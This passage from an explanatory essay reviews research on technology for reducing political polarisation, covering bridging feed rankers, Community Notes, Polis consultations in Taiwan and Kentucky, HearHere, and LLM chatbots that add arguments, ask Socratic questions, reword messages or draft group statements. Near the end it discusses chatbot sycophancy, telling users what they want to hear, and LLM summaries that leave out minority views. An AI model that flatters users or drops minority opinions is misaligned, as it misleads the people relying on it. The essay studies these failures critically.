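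About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way, so the pooled average reflects Democrats more than Republicans. The effect could differ between the parties. The smaller experiment on X found no such difference, which is somewhat reassuring.

Jigsaw partly funded the experiment, including the two rankers that used its software, and Jigsaw staff were among the co-authors. One of the two successful rankers therefore used a funder's product. I would not give this much weight, because other members of the team analysed the data and the preregistered plan limited their choices in the analysis.

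### Would a whole platform do better?

An effect of 1.5 points would cancel about two and a half years of growth in American affective polarisation. It is much smaller than the 5.4 points that one-off treatments produce on average, but *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform can keep an algorithm running and would see larger effects if it applied one to all its users.

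A platform could change its phone app, where most people use social media. The team also expects gains as users influence one another and as politicians and journalists adapt what they write. An experiment on scattered individuals can't test for these gains.

The point about phones is hard to dispute, but people who write posts for a living could also undermine the design. They would learn what the software rewards, and some would produce empty conciliatory wording. Community Notes already has a similar problem. Laprevotte cites research in which strategically placed accounts could manipulate the algorithm by faking agreement across parties, and simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

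The team's summary overstates the result by calling the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment shows only a reduction after a few months of continuous use. The team did not follow participants for years or check what happened after they returned to their ordinary feeds. Users who found the new feed slightly worse might also move to another platform, which an experiment with paid volunteers would not reveal.

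The earlier null results don't necessarily conflict with this small effect. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times the pooled effect of 0.027 here, so it could easily have missed a change this small. Some of the team behind the challenge are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky, a smaller social network, which may eventually show what happens when people use such feeds by choice.

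### Who decides what counts as bridging?

Community Notes uses raters' own disagreements to determine which divide a note has to cross, but its designers decided that there should be only one divide. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second divide and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. But when two people who share the same politics but differ over whether to trust health officials agree on a note, the algorithm doesn't count that as agreement across a divide.

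The feed experiments gave developers more discretion, because software had to judge each post's wording or likely appeal. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, but dropped it because the classifier mostly picked out long comments. They noticed that mistake, but a less obvious one could have shaped millions of feeds. Defining hostility is similarly difficult. A truthful post about a politician's attempt to overturn an election might well express hostility to a party and oppose cooperation with it, and a ranker that lowered such posts would hide something voters need to know.

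### What happens to dissent

Bridging also favours whatever both sides can already accept. Sunstein's example of the antislavery movement illustrates the problem, since slaveholders in the 1850s would have given an abolitionist's pamphlet little approval. A minority with an unpopular but correct view has the same problem today, and people with little power may be unable to make their case without offending their opponents.

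Community Notes provides evidence of this drawback. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the algorithm's estimates with data on political positions in 13 countries. The algorithm did find notes with support from both sides. But because it selects for that support, and the most divisive false claims are the hardest to correct by consensus, it left polarising content with too few corrections, including content about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite an argument that consensus-based moderation pressures raters in the minority to go along with the majority.

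Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus". Their rankers fit that aim to different degrees. The two that used Perspective only reordered posts already in the feed, so an angry post about a real injustice was still there for anyone who scrolled far enough. Diverse Approval and Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with others, and users had no way of knowing which posts had been removed.

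## Maps of opinion groups: Polis and HearHere

Community Notes calculates who usually disagrees with whom but doesn't show users the result. Polis, an open-source consultation website, draws a map of the disagreement and can show it to participants while they vote. In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe how the site works. Several of them developed it, beginning in 2012, and governments, journalists and political movements have used it since.

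Polis sorts people into groups by opinion, but it does not put them in an echo chamber. Everyone votes on the same pool of statements, and a person's group does not affect which statements they are shown next. It is still uncertain how people react when they see which group they belong to.

### From votes to a map

An organiser posts a question, usually with a few statements to start. Participants see one short statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements for others to vote on. They can't reply to anyone, which makes it harder to take the conversation off topic. Moderators can remove abusive or irrelevant statements.

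The software keeps the votes in a table, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Suppose ten people vote on three statements about Uber, the ride-hailing company:

| People | "Uber is better than a taxi" | "Uber competes unfairly" | "All drivers should insure their passengers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 and 9 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

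A method called principal component analysis then finds the two lines along which people's votes differ most. In this example, the first line runs from Uber's supporters to its critics, and the second mostly separates people by their view of insurance. Each person is a dot on a map with these lines as its axes, and people who vote alike appear close together.

Most people vote on only some of the statements. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, which pulls people who voted on few statements towards the middle of the map. To compensate, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. The software leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

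Next, Polis groups nearby dots. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that best separates the dots. Because the minimum is two, Polis always reports a division, even if opinions form one continuous cloud. If there are two groups in the ten-person example, they are people 1 to 7 and people 8 to 10.

Finally, the software looks for statements that every group supports:

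estimated agreement in a group = (1 + agree votes) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group)

consensus score = the groups' estimates multiplied together

The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from counting as certainty.

| Statement | Agree, larger group | Agree, smaller group | Total | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber is better | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 7 | 0.89 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Uber competes unfairly | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.09 |
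| Insure passengers | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 6 | 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.33 |

The insurance statement wins although the first statement has more votes. If the software had treated all ten people as one group, the first statement would have won by 0.67 to 0.58. The score protects minorities by giving a group of three as much weight as a group of seven. This also gives a small group nearly a veto, and makes the result depend on where the software drew the boundary between the groups.

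### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis took place in Taiwan in 2015. The government and a community of volunteer programmers had set up a consultation process called vTaiwan, and they used it to ask how the country should regulate Uber. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach other people. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people with fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained. (Other accounts count participants differently. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* puts them at more than 4,500.)

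The map showed one group in favour of Uber and one against it. Both groups wanted fair regulation and wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Wording made a large difference to agreement. The group against Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

The choice of question has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) classes a question about what makes a protest appropriate as controversial, but one about what makes a protest inappropriate as consensual. An organiser can therefore find more agreement by changing the question.

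The organisers of the Uber consultation held a two-hour public meeting to refine its results, and the transport ministry later revised several rules. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng credit the consultation with influencing the rules but criticise the way Polis divided people.

Moats and Tseng obtained data on how the groups changed from day to day. The software found four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Both final groups supported many of the same statements, and Moats and Tseng argue that the division into two camps hid more nuanced positions. The organisers had asked whether Uber's service needed to follow the same laws as taxis, a yes-or-no question that made two camps more likely. Moats and Tseng's diagrams count only the agree votes, which they acknowledge may make the groups look less divided than they were.

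Small and colleagues' figures give some support to each side of this argument. The division between Uber's supporters and critics was real. The axis separating them accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, whereas each axis would account for only 1% or 2% if votes on the 98 statements were unrelated. But the second axis added just 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation, and two people on the same side could still disagree about a great deal.

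### Eight thousand people in Kentucky

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to ask residents what they wanted from a 25-year plan. Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped fund the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, provided software to analyse the answers. According to GovTech, 7,890 residents took part over 33 days, contributing 3,940 ideas and casting more than a million votes. Doug Gorman, who leads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might draw 23 people, of whom 20 would be unhappy.

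Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that more than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, adds that participants closely resembled the local population. But the average participant cast about 127 votes, covering only 3% of the ideas. Almost all of the vote table was therefore empty, so a map drawn from it has to rely heavily on estimates.

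Bowling Green had already used Polis in 2018. According to its summary, *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* covers more than 2,000 people and 600 statements. Some statements were about immigration and LGBTQ rights, but people mostly wanted to discuss subjects they agreed on, such as traffic and job training. The organisation that runs Polis titled its own account *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*.

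That headline overstates the evidence. The Kentucky and Taiwan figures measure agreement on statements, and residents may already have agreed about traffic before they used the website. They can also agree about traffic and still disagree as much as ever about immigration, or intensely dislike the other party. To find out whether Polis reduces polarisation, researchers would have to measure participants' opinions and feelings before and after they used it, and compare them with people who did not.

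Nobody appears to have run such a test. Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had established how the map affects people's behaviour in a conversation. Polis would be unusually easy to test because organisers can already turn the map off, show a simple list of agreed and divisive statements, or show the full map. They could randomly assign participants in the same consultation to these three versions and add a feeling thermometer at the end.

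### Would seeing the groups help?

The developers hoped that a map showing people their common ground as well as their groups would help to resolve deadlocked issues. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that participants can use the groups to learn what people who think differently believe. For example, an Uber driver who assumes that taxi drivers oppose every change might discover that they want better taxis too.

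The opposite expectation is that people will identify with the group the software puts them in. If social comparison makes people more extreme, a map that shows them where their group stands could have this effect without any discussion. Polis may make this worse, because people who click on a group see the statements that best distinguish it from everyone else. Polis ranks these partly by dividing the group's estimated agreement by that of everyone outside it. In the example, the statement that Uber is better scores 0.89 ÷ 0.20, or about 4.4, for the larger group, while the insurance statement scores only 0.93 because agreement with it is similar inside and outside the group.

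The most relevant experiments are in *Polarizing Political Polls* (Holder and Bearfield, 2023), though they tested charts of party opinion and not Polis. In one experiment, 1,212 Americans rated their support for five fairly obscure policies from 0 to 100. Before rating each policy, some people saw a chart with one dot for Democrats' support and another for Republicans'. Others saw the average for all US adults, a sentence about which party was in favour, or a neutral image.

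| What people saw | Gap between left- and right-leaning participants |
|---|---|
| Neutral image | 11.7 points |
| Sentence about the parties | 15.1 points |
| Chart of the two parties | 19.8 points |

The chart of all adults did not significantly change the gap. Holder and Bearfield then tried to design a chart that would reduce polarisation. In an experiment with 750 people, they showed some participants hundreds of dots, each representing one simulated person, to show how much the parties overlapped. This display looks much more like a Polis map than the earlier charts do. But the gap was 12.9 points wider among people who saw dots for the two parties than among the comparison group. Dots for all adults, without party labels, again made no significant difference.

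These results are a serious warning, but the researchers invented the numbers in the charts. The charts showed the parties about 33 points apart on average, almost three times the gap among people who saw the neutral image. Participants therefore moved towards an exaggerated version of their own party's views. An accurate chart might have the opposite effect on people who overestimate how far apart the parties are.

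An earlier experiment by Holder and Bearfield, with 927 people and more realistic figures on gun control, did not clearly drive the parties apart. Moderate conservatives became more supportive of conservative policies, but the strongest conservatives became more supportive of gun control, since their party was less opposed to it than they were. The choice of topic may explain the different result, because people already know where the parties stand on guns. Polis groups have no long-standing names or loyalties, so people may care less about matching "group A" than about matching their party.

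Some evidence suggests that learning about common ground also helps. In *Bridging America's Divide on Abortion, Guns and Immigration*, the researchers identified principles about human rights or polite behaviour that most Americans accept. They told randomly selected participants that they and people who thought differently shared these principles, then let them hear an opposing view. These participants moved towards the centre on abortion and immigration, compared with a control group. ProMarket's *Getting Partisans to Listen to One Another Can Reduce Political Polarization* (2023) describes the effect on immigration as the weaker of the two.

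This supports showing people what they agree on, but not necessarily showing them their groups. The simple version of Polis, which lists statements without a map, looks like the safer choice until someone tests both. Even if the map corrects false beliefs about the other side, the benefit may not last. The meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues included corrections of this kind, and most of the average effect across its treatments disappeared within a week.

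### When AI writes the overview

Polis's own calculations use only votes, not the text of the statements. But few people will read all 3,940 ideas from Bowling Green, so a Jigsaw tool called Sensemaker used an LLM to sort them into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. Lukensmeyer was impressed that it identified a local concern that the city should not try to become another Nashville. Google Cloud, which sells the technology, reports in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected its report to lead to a better plan.

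An LLM's summary can also leave out some people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs for this. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions, had the LLMs summarise them, and scored how well each summary reflected each person's opinion. People could not judge every pairing of summary and opinion, so the researchers trained a smaller AI model on 3,600 human assessments, tested it on another 900, and used it to score the summaries.

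For two of the questions, the team collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, summaries represented people who said yes less well than those who said no, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the difference was about 0.02. When the team instead used software to pick out unusual opinions, the average differences were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority does not by itself explain the gaps.

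The gap of 0.08 is larger than the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 LLMs, which was only 0.07. Better models may not solve the problem, because people who saw themselves as a minority got lower scores with every model tested. The study's main weakness is its judge, whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own assessments. Newer LLMs may also perform differently.

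In an opinion overview, such omissions are more harmful than ordinary mistakes. A summary that leaves out a minority makes the group look more united than it is, and members of that minority may conclude that nobody shares their view. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for methods that represent different perspectives without turning them into a false consensus. Polis organisers can partly check for omissions by comparing the summary with the statements each group supported, but this works only for minorities large enough to form a group.

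### HearHere's two screens

Polis asks people to vote on statements. *HearHere* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead places people on a map according to what they write, to make them aware of the value of reading different perspectives. It is an early AI system built around two specially trained classifiers.

The first screen, the news viewer, shows ten articles about a political issue. One of the classifiers labels each article as conservative or liberal and estimates how extreme it is. Users move a slider to choose the mixture, from all conservative to all liberal with three steps in between. They can also sort the articles by extremeness.

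On the second screen, the opinion map, users write a comment or choose one of 20 examples. The software converts the comment into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then reduces them to a position on the map. The user's comment appears as a yellow dot among red dots for conservative comments and blue dots for liberal ones. Users can point at any dot to read the comment.

The red and blue dots came from two online communities, one on each side of politics, so the map had no group for moderates, although 57 of the 94 people in the study called themselves moderate. The map also resembled the party-coloured dots that widened the gap in Holder and Bearfield's experiment, and it did not identify statements that both sides supported. The compression method keeps similar comments together but distorts longer distances, so a dot's position does not reliably show how extreme a comment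 is.

### What three days of use changed

Jeon and colleagues recruited 122 people and analysed the 94 who completed the study. Participants used HearHere for about 15 minutes a day for three days and covered six issues, including the minimum wage and the rights of disabled people. Before and after using it, they answered five questions about habits that help people avoid echo chambers. The average score rose by far more than chance would explain, and scores on four of the five questions also rose significantly.

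But the researchers changed the questions between the two surveys. The first asked, for example, how often people read things they disagreed with, while the second asked how often they *would* read them. Someone who answers "rarely" and then "often" may only be expressing a good intention. The study had no control group that answered both surveys without using HearHere, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise the system caused.

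The reading records are more concrete but not much more informative. Of the articles participants read, 52% came from the opposing side. HearHere supplied equal numbers from each side, so participants would have reached about 50% by choosing at random. The researchers did not record what participants had read before the study. Two of the six other people interviewed beforehand said they never read articles from outlets on the other side, so an even split may be an improvement for some people.

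About 90% of participants chose one of the example comments on the opinion map instead of writing their own, so the map showed most people the position of a ready-made comment they more or less agreed with. It is hard to know whether they would have reacted more strongly if the map had placed their own words on one side.

Scores rose in every group except people with a strong interest in politics and a clear political stance, whose score fell slightly. Jeon and colleagues interpret the fall as resistance to opposing views, but it was well within what chance would produce. Only 17 participants had a strong interest in politics, and some of them had neutral views. The evidence that the system did not help this group is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse. In interviews, one of these users wanted the map to show more progressive opinions like their own, and another wanted help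 finding more conservative news. A slider that lets people choose their own mixture could easily meet such requests.

The HearHere study's results concern people's willingness to look at other views. HearHere was not designed to change anyone's political position, and the study did not test whether it did, or measure hostility towards the other side. People who are willing to look at other views may not do so regularly, and those who do may not become less polarised. In the experiments on Facebook and Twitter, people who saw more from the other side usually kept their opinions.

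### Newer tools and a different goal

Since HearHere, public consultations have grown faster than the evidence on polarisation. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* describes a national successor to the Kentucky consultation. Organisers invited people from all 435 congressional districts, and more than 2,500 had contributed when WNKY reported on it.

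California set up an online consultation, Engaged California, after the Los Angeles fires of early 2025. Lukensmeyer says tens of thousands of people took part. They could write in any of eight languages, but the site did not translate their comments, so many could not read comments in other languages. This separated people more thoroughly than Polis does, though by language rather than opinion.

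*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system with a different goal, which is to help people who lose a decision still accept it as legitimate. The system shows participants a wide range of beliefs, along with the voices and backgrounds of the people who hold them. According to the paper, acceptance depends more on whether people think the process was fair than on the result. If that is right, an opinion overview could be useful even if it leaves issue and affective polarisation unchanged. Organisers would then need to ask the losing side whether it accepts the decision, because neither the number of agreed statements nor the feeling thermometer measures this.

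## AI that takes part in the conversation: adding arguments, asking questions and drafting common statements

Polis and HearHere show people what others think. Other tools take part in the discussion by adding arguments, rewording messages, questioning participants or drafting a statement for the group to approve. Unlike a map or a ranked feed, these tools can respond to what a person has just written. They can also have more influence over what people end up thinking, so it matters whether they steer people towards particular views as well as whether they reduce polarisation.

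### A bot that fills gaps

One possible remedy for group polarisation is to supply the arguments a like-minded group lacks. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that looks for arguments nobody in a discussion has made.

The researchers asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society across Europe open-ended questions about AI in health care, then sorted the answers into a list of distinct arguments for the bot to use. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list and picked one of the missing arguments at random. The bot posted it as a question ("Have you considered reliability?") with a short explanation, but did not ask anyone to reply.

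The researchers randomly assigned each group either no bot or a bot called Alex, whose label varied. The table shows the average number of different arguments in each group.

| Label on the bot | First experiment (1,786 people) | Second experiment (2,611 people) |
|---|---|---|
| (No bot) | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| None, so it looked like a participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
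| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups with a bot made between 0.8 and 2 more arguments than groups without one. The bot supplied three arguments, so the whole increase could come from people taking up its suggestions. When the bot was a moderator, the preregistered measure, the number of different arguments each person made, rose by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. The effect was smaller in the first experiment and absent in the second when the bot looked like an ordinary participant.

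The estimated effect was 0.23 standard deviations when the moderator wasn't disclosed as AI and 0.15 when it was, but chance could easily explain the difference. Disclosure may weaken the effect somewhat, but it evidently doesn't eliminate it.

Participants noticed the new arguments but did not think the discussion was fairer. In the second experiment, people with a bot moderator rated the discussion almost 0.2 standard deviations lower on how well it represented different views, whether or not the label mentioned AI. People in all four bot conditions also felt they had less opportunity to contribute. In the first experiment, the effect on how well people thought different views were represented was weaker, and there was no effect on how much opportunity they felt they had to contribute. If people disliked the bot, it was probably because it interrupted them rather than because it was AI.

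Vuk and colleagues also expected the bot to even out participation, partly because a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. The bot had no effect on how evenly people participated. Asch's dissenter openly took a position, whereas this bot raised a point and then said nothing until its next turn, which may be too little support for someone who feels outnumbered.

The experiments did not test whether the bot prevents polarisation in like-minded groups, because the researchers did not sort people by opinion. They also chose AI in health care as the topic partly because people were still open to unfamiliar perspectives on it. Picking arguments at random could even backfire. In a group that opposes gun control, most of the arguments nobody has raised will favour gun control, but some will be further reasons to oppose it, and the bot might supply one of those. Someone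 also has to decide which arguments belong on the list, which is harder for immigration than for AI in health care.

### Chatbots that argue back

A bot can also take a side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people to prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. One version opposed whatever the person argued, another supported it, and a third stayed balanced. Each person then discussed the same issue by text with another person.

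People who had talked to the opposing chatbot were more likely to change their initial opinion, but they trusted the chatbot less. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner. These results are tentative, with only about 28 people per chatbot, but they suggest that designers face a trade-off between getting people to reconsider and keeping their trust.

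*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two larger experiments, with 1,035 people in total, in which chatbots argued against each person's most polarised political views. Opinions changed here too, and issue polarisation fell. As in the Finnish immigration experiment, a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the fall because of regression to the mean.

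In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter told a chatbot to move people's opinions towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Among 811 Americans, it made opinions on US support for Ukraine more moderate than a control chatbot did. But on immigration it did no better than human persuaders or a fixed text, and affective polarisation hardly changed. An earlier version of the paper describes the control chatbot as confirming users' views, while a later one calls it neutral. If it did confirm their views, it may have caused part of the difference on Ukraine by making people more extreme.

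The midpoint of a survey scale is also an odd target, because it depends on how the researcher worded the question and there is no reason to think it represents the right policy. A company that can tell a chatbot to move people to the midpoint, 4, could just as easily choose 6 instead.

### Rewording messages between opponents

One way to avoid steering people is for the AI to change how they express an opinion but not the opinion itself. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tried this in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They put 1,574 Americans into pairs who disagreed about gun regulation and asked each pair to chat by text.

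In a random selection of the pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM. When that person wrote a first message of more than four words, the software held it back and offered three alternatives. It did the same at every other turn after that. The alternatives used three techniques:

- restating the partner's point, to show that the writer had understood it
- validating the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing with it
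- making the message more polite

The writer could send an alternative, edit it, or send the original. Relational assistance at Carnegie Mellon had similar aims but proposed messages before people had written anything.

People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, according to the paper. This rate is uncertain because the paper reports 1,798 accepted suggestions in one place but 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, in another. The replacements were warmer and acknowledged the other person more often than the originals, but covered the same topics.

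People whose partner had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, for example on whether they felt heard and understood. Both partners also became more willing to respect opponents' views and let them make their case, which Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity. As the researchers had predicted, neither partner's views on gun policy changed.

Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. Nearly all the rest still answered the final survey, so the researchers could compare everyone they had assigned. They also compared people who stayed long enough to receive one, two, three or four prompts. These later comparisons are fair only if the prompts did not affect who stayed, and the researchers' tests supported that assumption.

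This result is encouraging if polarisation is mainly a problem of how opponents treat one another. But respecting people who disagree about guns differs from feeling warmer towards the other party, and Argyle and colleagues suggest only that such respect may be a first step.

### Questions instead of answers

A more cautious kind of chatbot asks people about their own reasoning. In *Beyond argumentation* (2025), José Ramón Enríquez, a researcher at Stanford University, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants that he ran on *Deliberation.io*, an open-source website for public discussion.

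What appears to be the registration for these experiments, Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, describes the tool and the alternatives. The "Socratic" chatbot asks open-ended questions about a person's argument and gives no answers or opinions of its own. The first experiment asked whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns, and compared the chatbot with several other activities:

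- writing a paragraph in support of one's view, without AI
- talking to an AI about one's feelings on the issue and how to manage them
- having an AI correct one's grammar

Socratic dialogue with the chatbot moderated extreme positions more than any of the three comparisons, each of which tests a different explanation. If thinking about the issue were enough, the paragraph should have worked as well as the dialogue. If people only needed to calm down, the conversation about feelings should have worked, and if using any AI made people more moderate, grammar correction should have worked too.

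The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, most of all on abortion. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The donations are useful evidence because people are less likely to give away money than to tick a milder answer just to please a researcher.

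The researchers measured positions on a scale from −5 to +5, but the paper's summary gives only the direction of the shifts, not their size. The registration gives a rough guide to size. In it, the researchers calculated that the 1,500 people planned for the first experiment would be enough to detect a difference of about 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who moved towards a compromise. A much smaller effect would probably have gone undetected.

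It is a little surprising that this worked, because the chatbot prompts people to argue for their own view, and research on repeated expression suggests that this should make them more extreme. Enríquez analysed the conversations and found that people considered other perspectives more, but did not argue any better. Perhaps people think of objections when asked "why do you think that?" but not when restating an opinion to friends.

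The chatbot's effects were concentrated among people who were less sure of their position, more easily influenced by political leaders and less used to talking to the other party. These people may have taken an extreme position from their party without thinking much about it. Supporters of the two parties agreed more on abortion at the start than on the other issues, which may have made a compromise easier to find. The chatbot seems to have had less effect on confident partisans when the issue offered little common ground.

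Only some of the effects remained a month later. Moderation on one issue barely spread to others, so a platform would need a separate conversation for each. Participants across conditions felt equally in control of their views, which counts against the idea that the questions manipulated them, though people do not always notice when someone is leading them.

### Ordinary chatbots did not bring the parties closer

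Most people who discuss politics with AI use a general-purpose chatbot, not one built to ask Socratic questions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of six general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, with that of Deliberative Polls.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with an LLM, and the rest discussed travel with one. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. People rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

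About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as opinion had in the Deliberative Polls, which did not happen among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLMs' influence was broadly desirable, since Deliberative Polls expose people to balanced information and opposing views.

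But the polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the LLM conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be due to chance. The spread of opinion among all participants grew by about 0.1 points after the LLM conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. The increase was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel, so it is weak evidence that LLMs make opinions more extreme.

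Average opinion can move, as it did in the polls, without the parties getting any closer. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal 7 and Republicans rate it 4. If an LLM explains the proposal's advantages and both averages rise by half a point, the gap is still 3. In a mixed group, Republicans might hear why Democrats like the proposal, and Democrats might hear why Republicans don't, so the two averages could move towards each other.

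The comparison with the polls is only rough. The LLM conversations lacked the polls' experts, briefing material and human opponents, and the participants were different people, surveyed years apart. The researchers did not preregister the analysis of the party gap. Half the topics concerned chatbot design, on which the parties have less settled positions than on taxes.

These results don't contradict Enríquez's. He studied people with extreme positions on a few issues, while *DeliberationBench* measured the average gap between the parties over dozens of proposals. The Socratic chatbot also had instructions to question people's reasoning, whereas Hewitt and colleagues gave their LLMs only minimal prompts to act as discussion partners. The most likely reading is that how a chatbot behaves matters more than whether someone talks to one, although no experiment has directly compared these two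 kinds of chatbot.

### An echo chamber for one

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear, may explain why the party gap did not shrink. A chatbot that agrees with its user fits the definition of an echo chamber, even though the user is the only person in it. It can supply endless one-sided arguments and let the user repeat an opinion any number of times. But the user doesn't see other people's opinions, so social comparison should play a smaller part than in a like-minded group.

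*DeliberationBench* did not test this explanation, but its results are weak evidence against it. If flattery mattered, one might expect the LLMs that people liked most to have had a different effect. Participants found DeepSeek more compelling and enjoyable than GPT-5, but all six LLMs changed opinions in much the same way. The evidence is only weak because a chatbot can be likeable without flattering people, and all six may have flattered people to a similar degree.

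*Designed to Agree*, an article on chatbot design, describes a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs, and respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction. This is a reason to take seriously the worry that chatbots reinforce what users already believe, but doubt is a poor measure of harm. People may doubt their beliefs less after using a chatbot because it gives them accurate information, or because they mostly ask it about practical matters such as recipes.

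In Song and colleagues' study, people who had used the supportive chatbot were more agreeable towards the next person they talked to, which suggests that flattery may preserve opinions without increasing hostility. A single conversation can't show the effects of using the same chatbot every day.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that politically slanted advice does least damage when a person's political preferences and factual beliefs already match, and most when they don't. This partly contradicts the usual intuition about echo chambers. For example, a voter who dislikes immigration and already believes that it lowers wages learns little from a chatbot that repeats this, while one who dislikes immigration but doubts that it affects wages could come to believe that it lowers them. If the model is right, flattering chatbots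 are a bigger risk to people with mixed views than to committed partisans. This result is theoretical and depends on how well the model describes real users and chatbots.

### Drafting a statement for the group

The designs described so far leave people to find common ground themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system that drafts statements of common ground for them, and named it the Habermas Machine. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

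The machine works like a mediator who meets each side separately. A group, usually of five people, goes through these steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of between 10 and 200 words.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election.
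4. The group receives a set of statements, which each person rates and ranks. A real election picks the winner.
5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those.
7. Each person chooses between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

The machine uses the prediction in step 3 to look for a text that each member is likely to support. A chatbot that summarises a discussion may describe everyone's opinion accurately but still produce a text that nobody would sign.

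The elections use a counting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose four members of a group of seven would support a compromise and three prefer a different statement. If only first choices counted and the LLM wrote two versions of the compromise, the four might divide equally between them, and the other statement would win with three votes to two for each version.

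### Did people prefer the machine's statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time.

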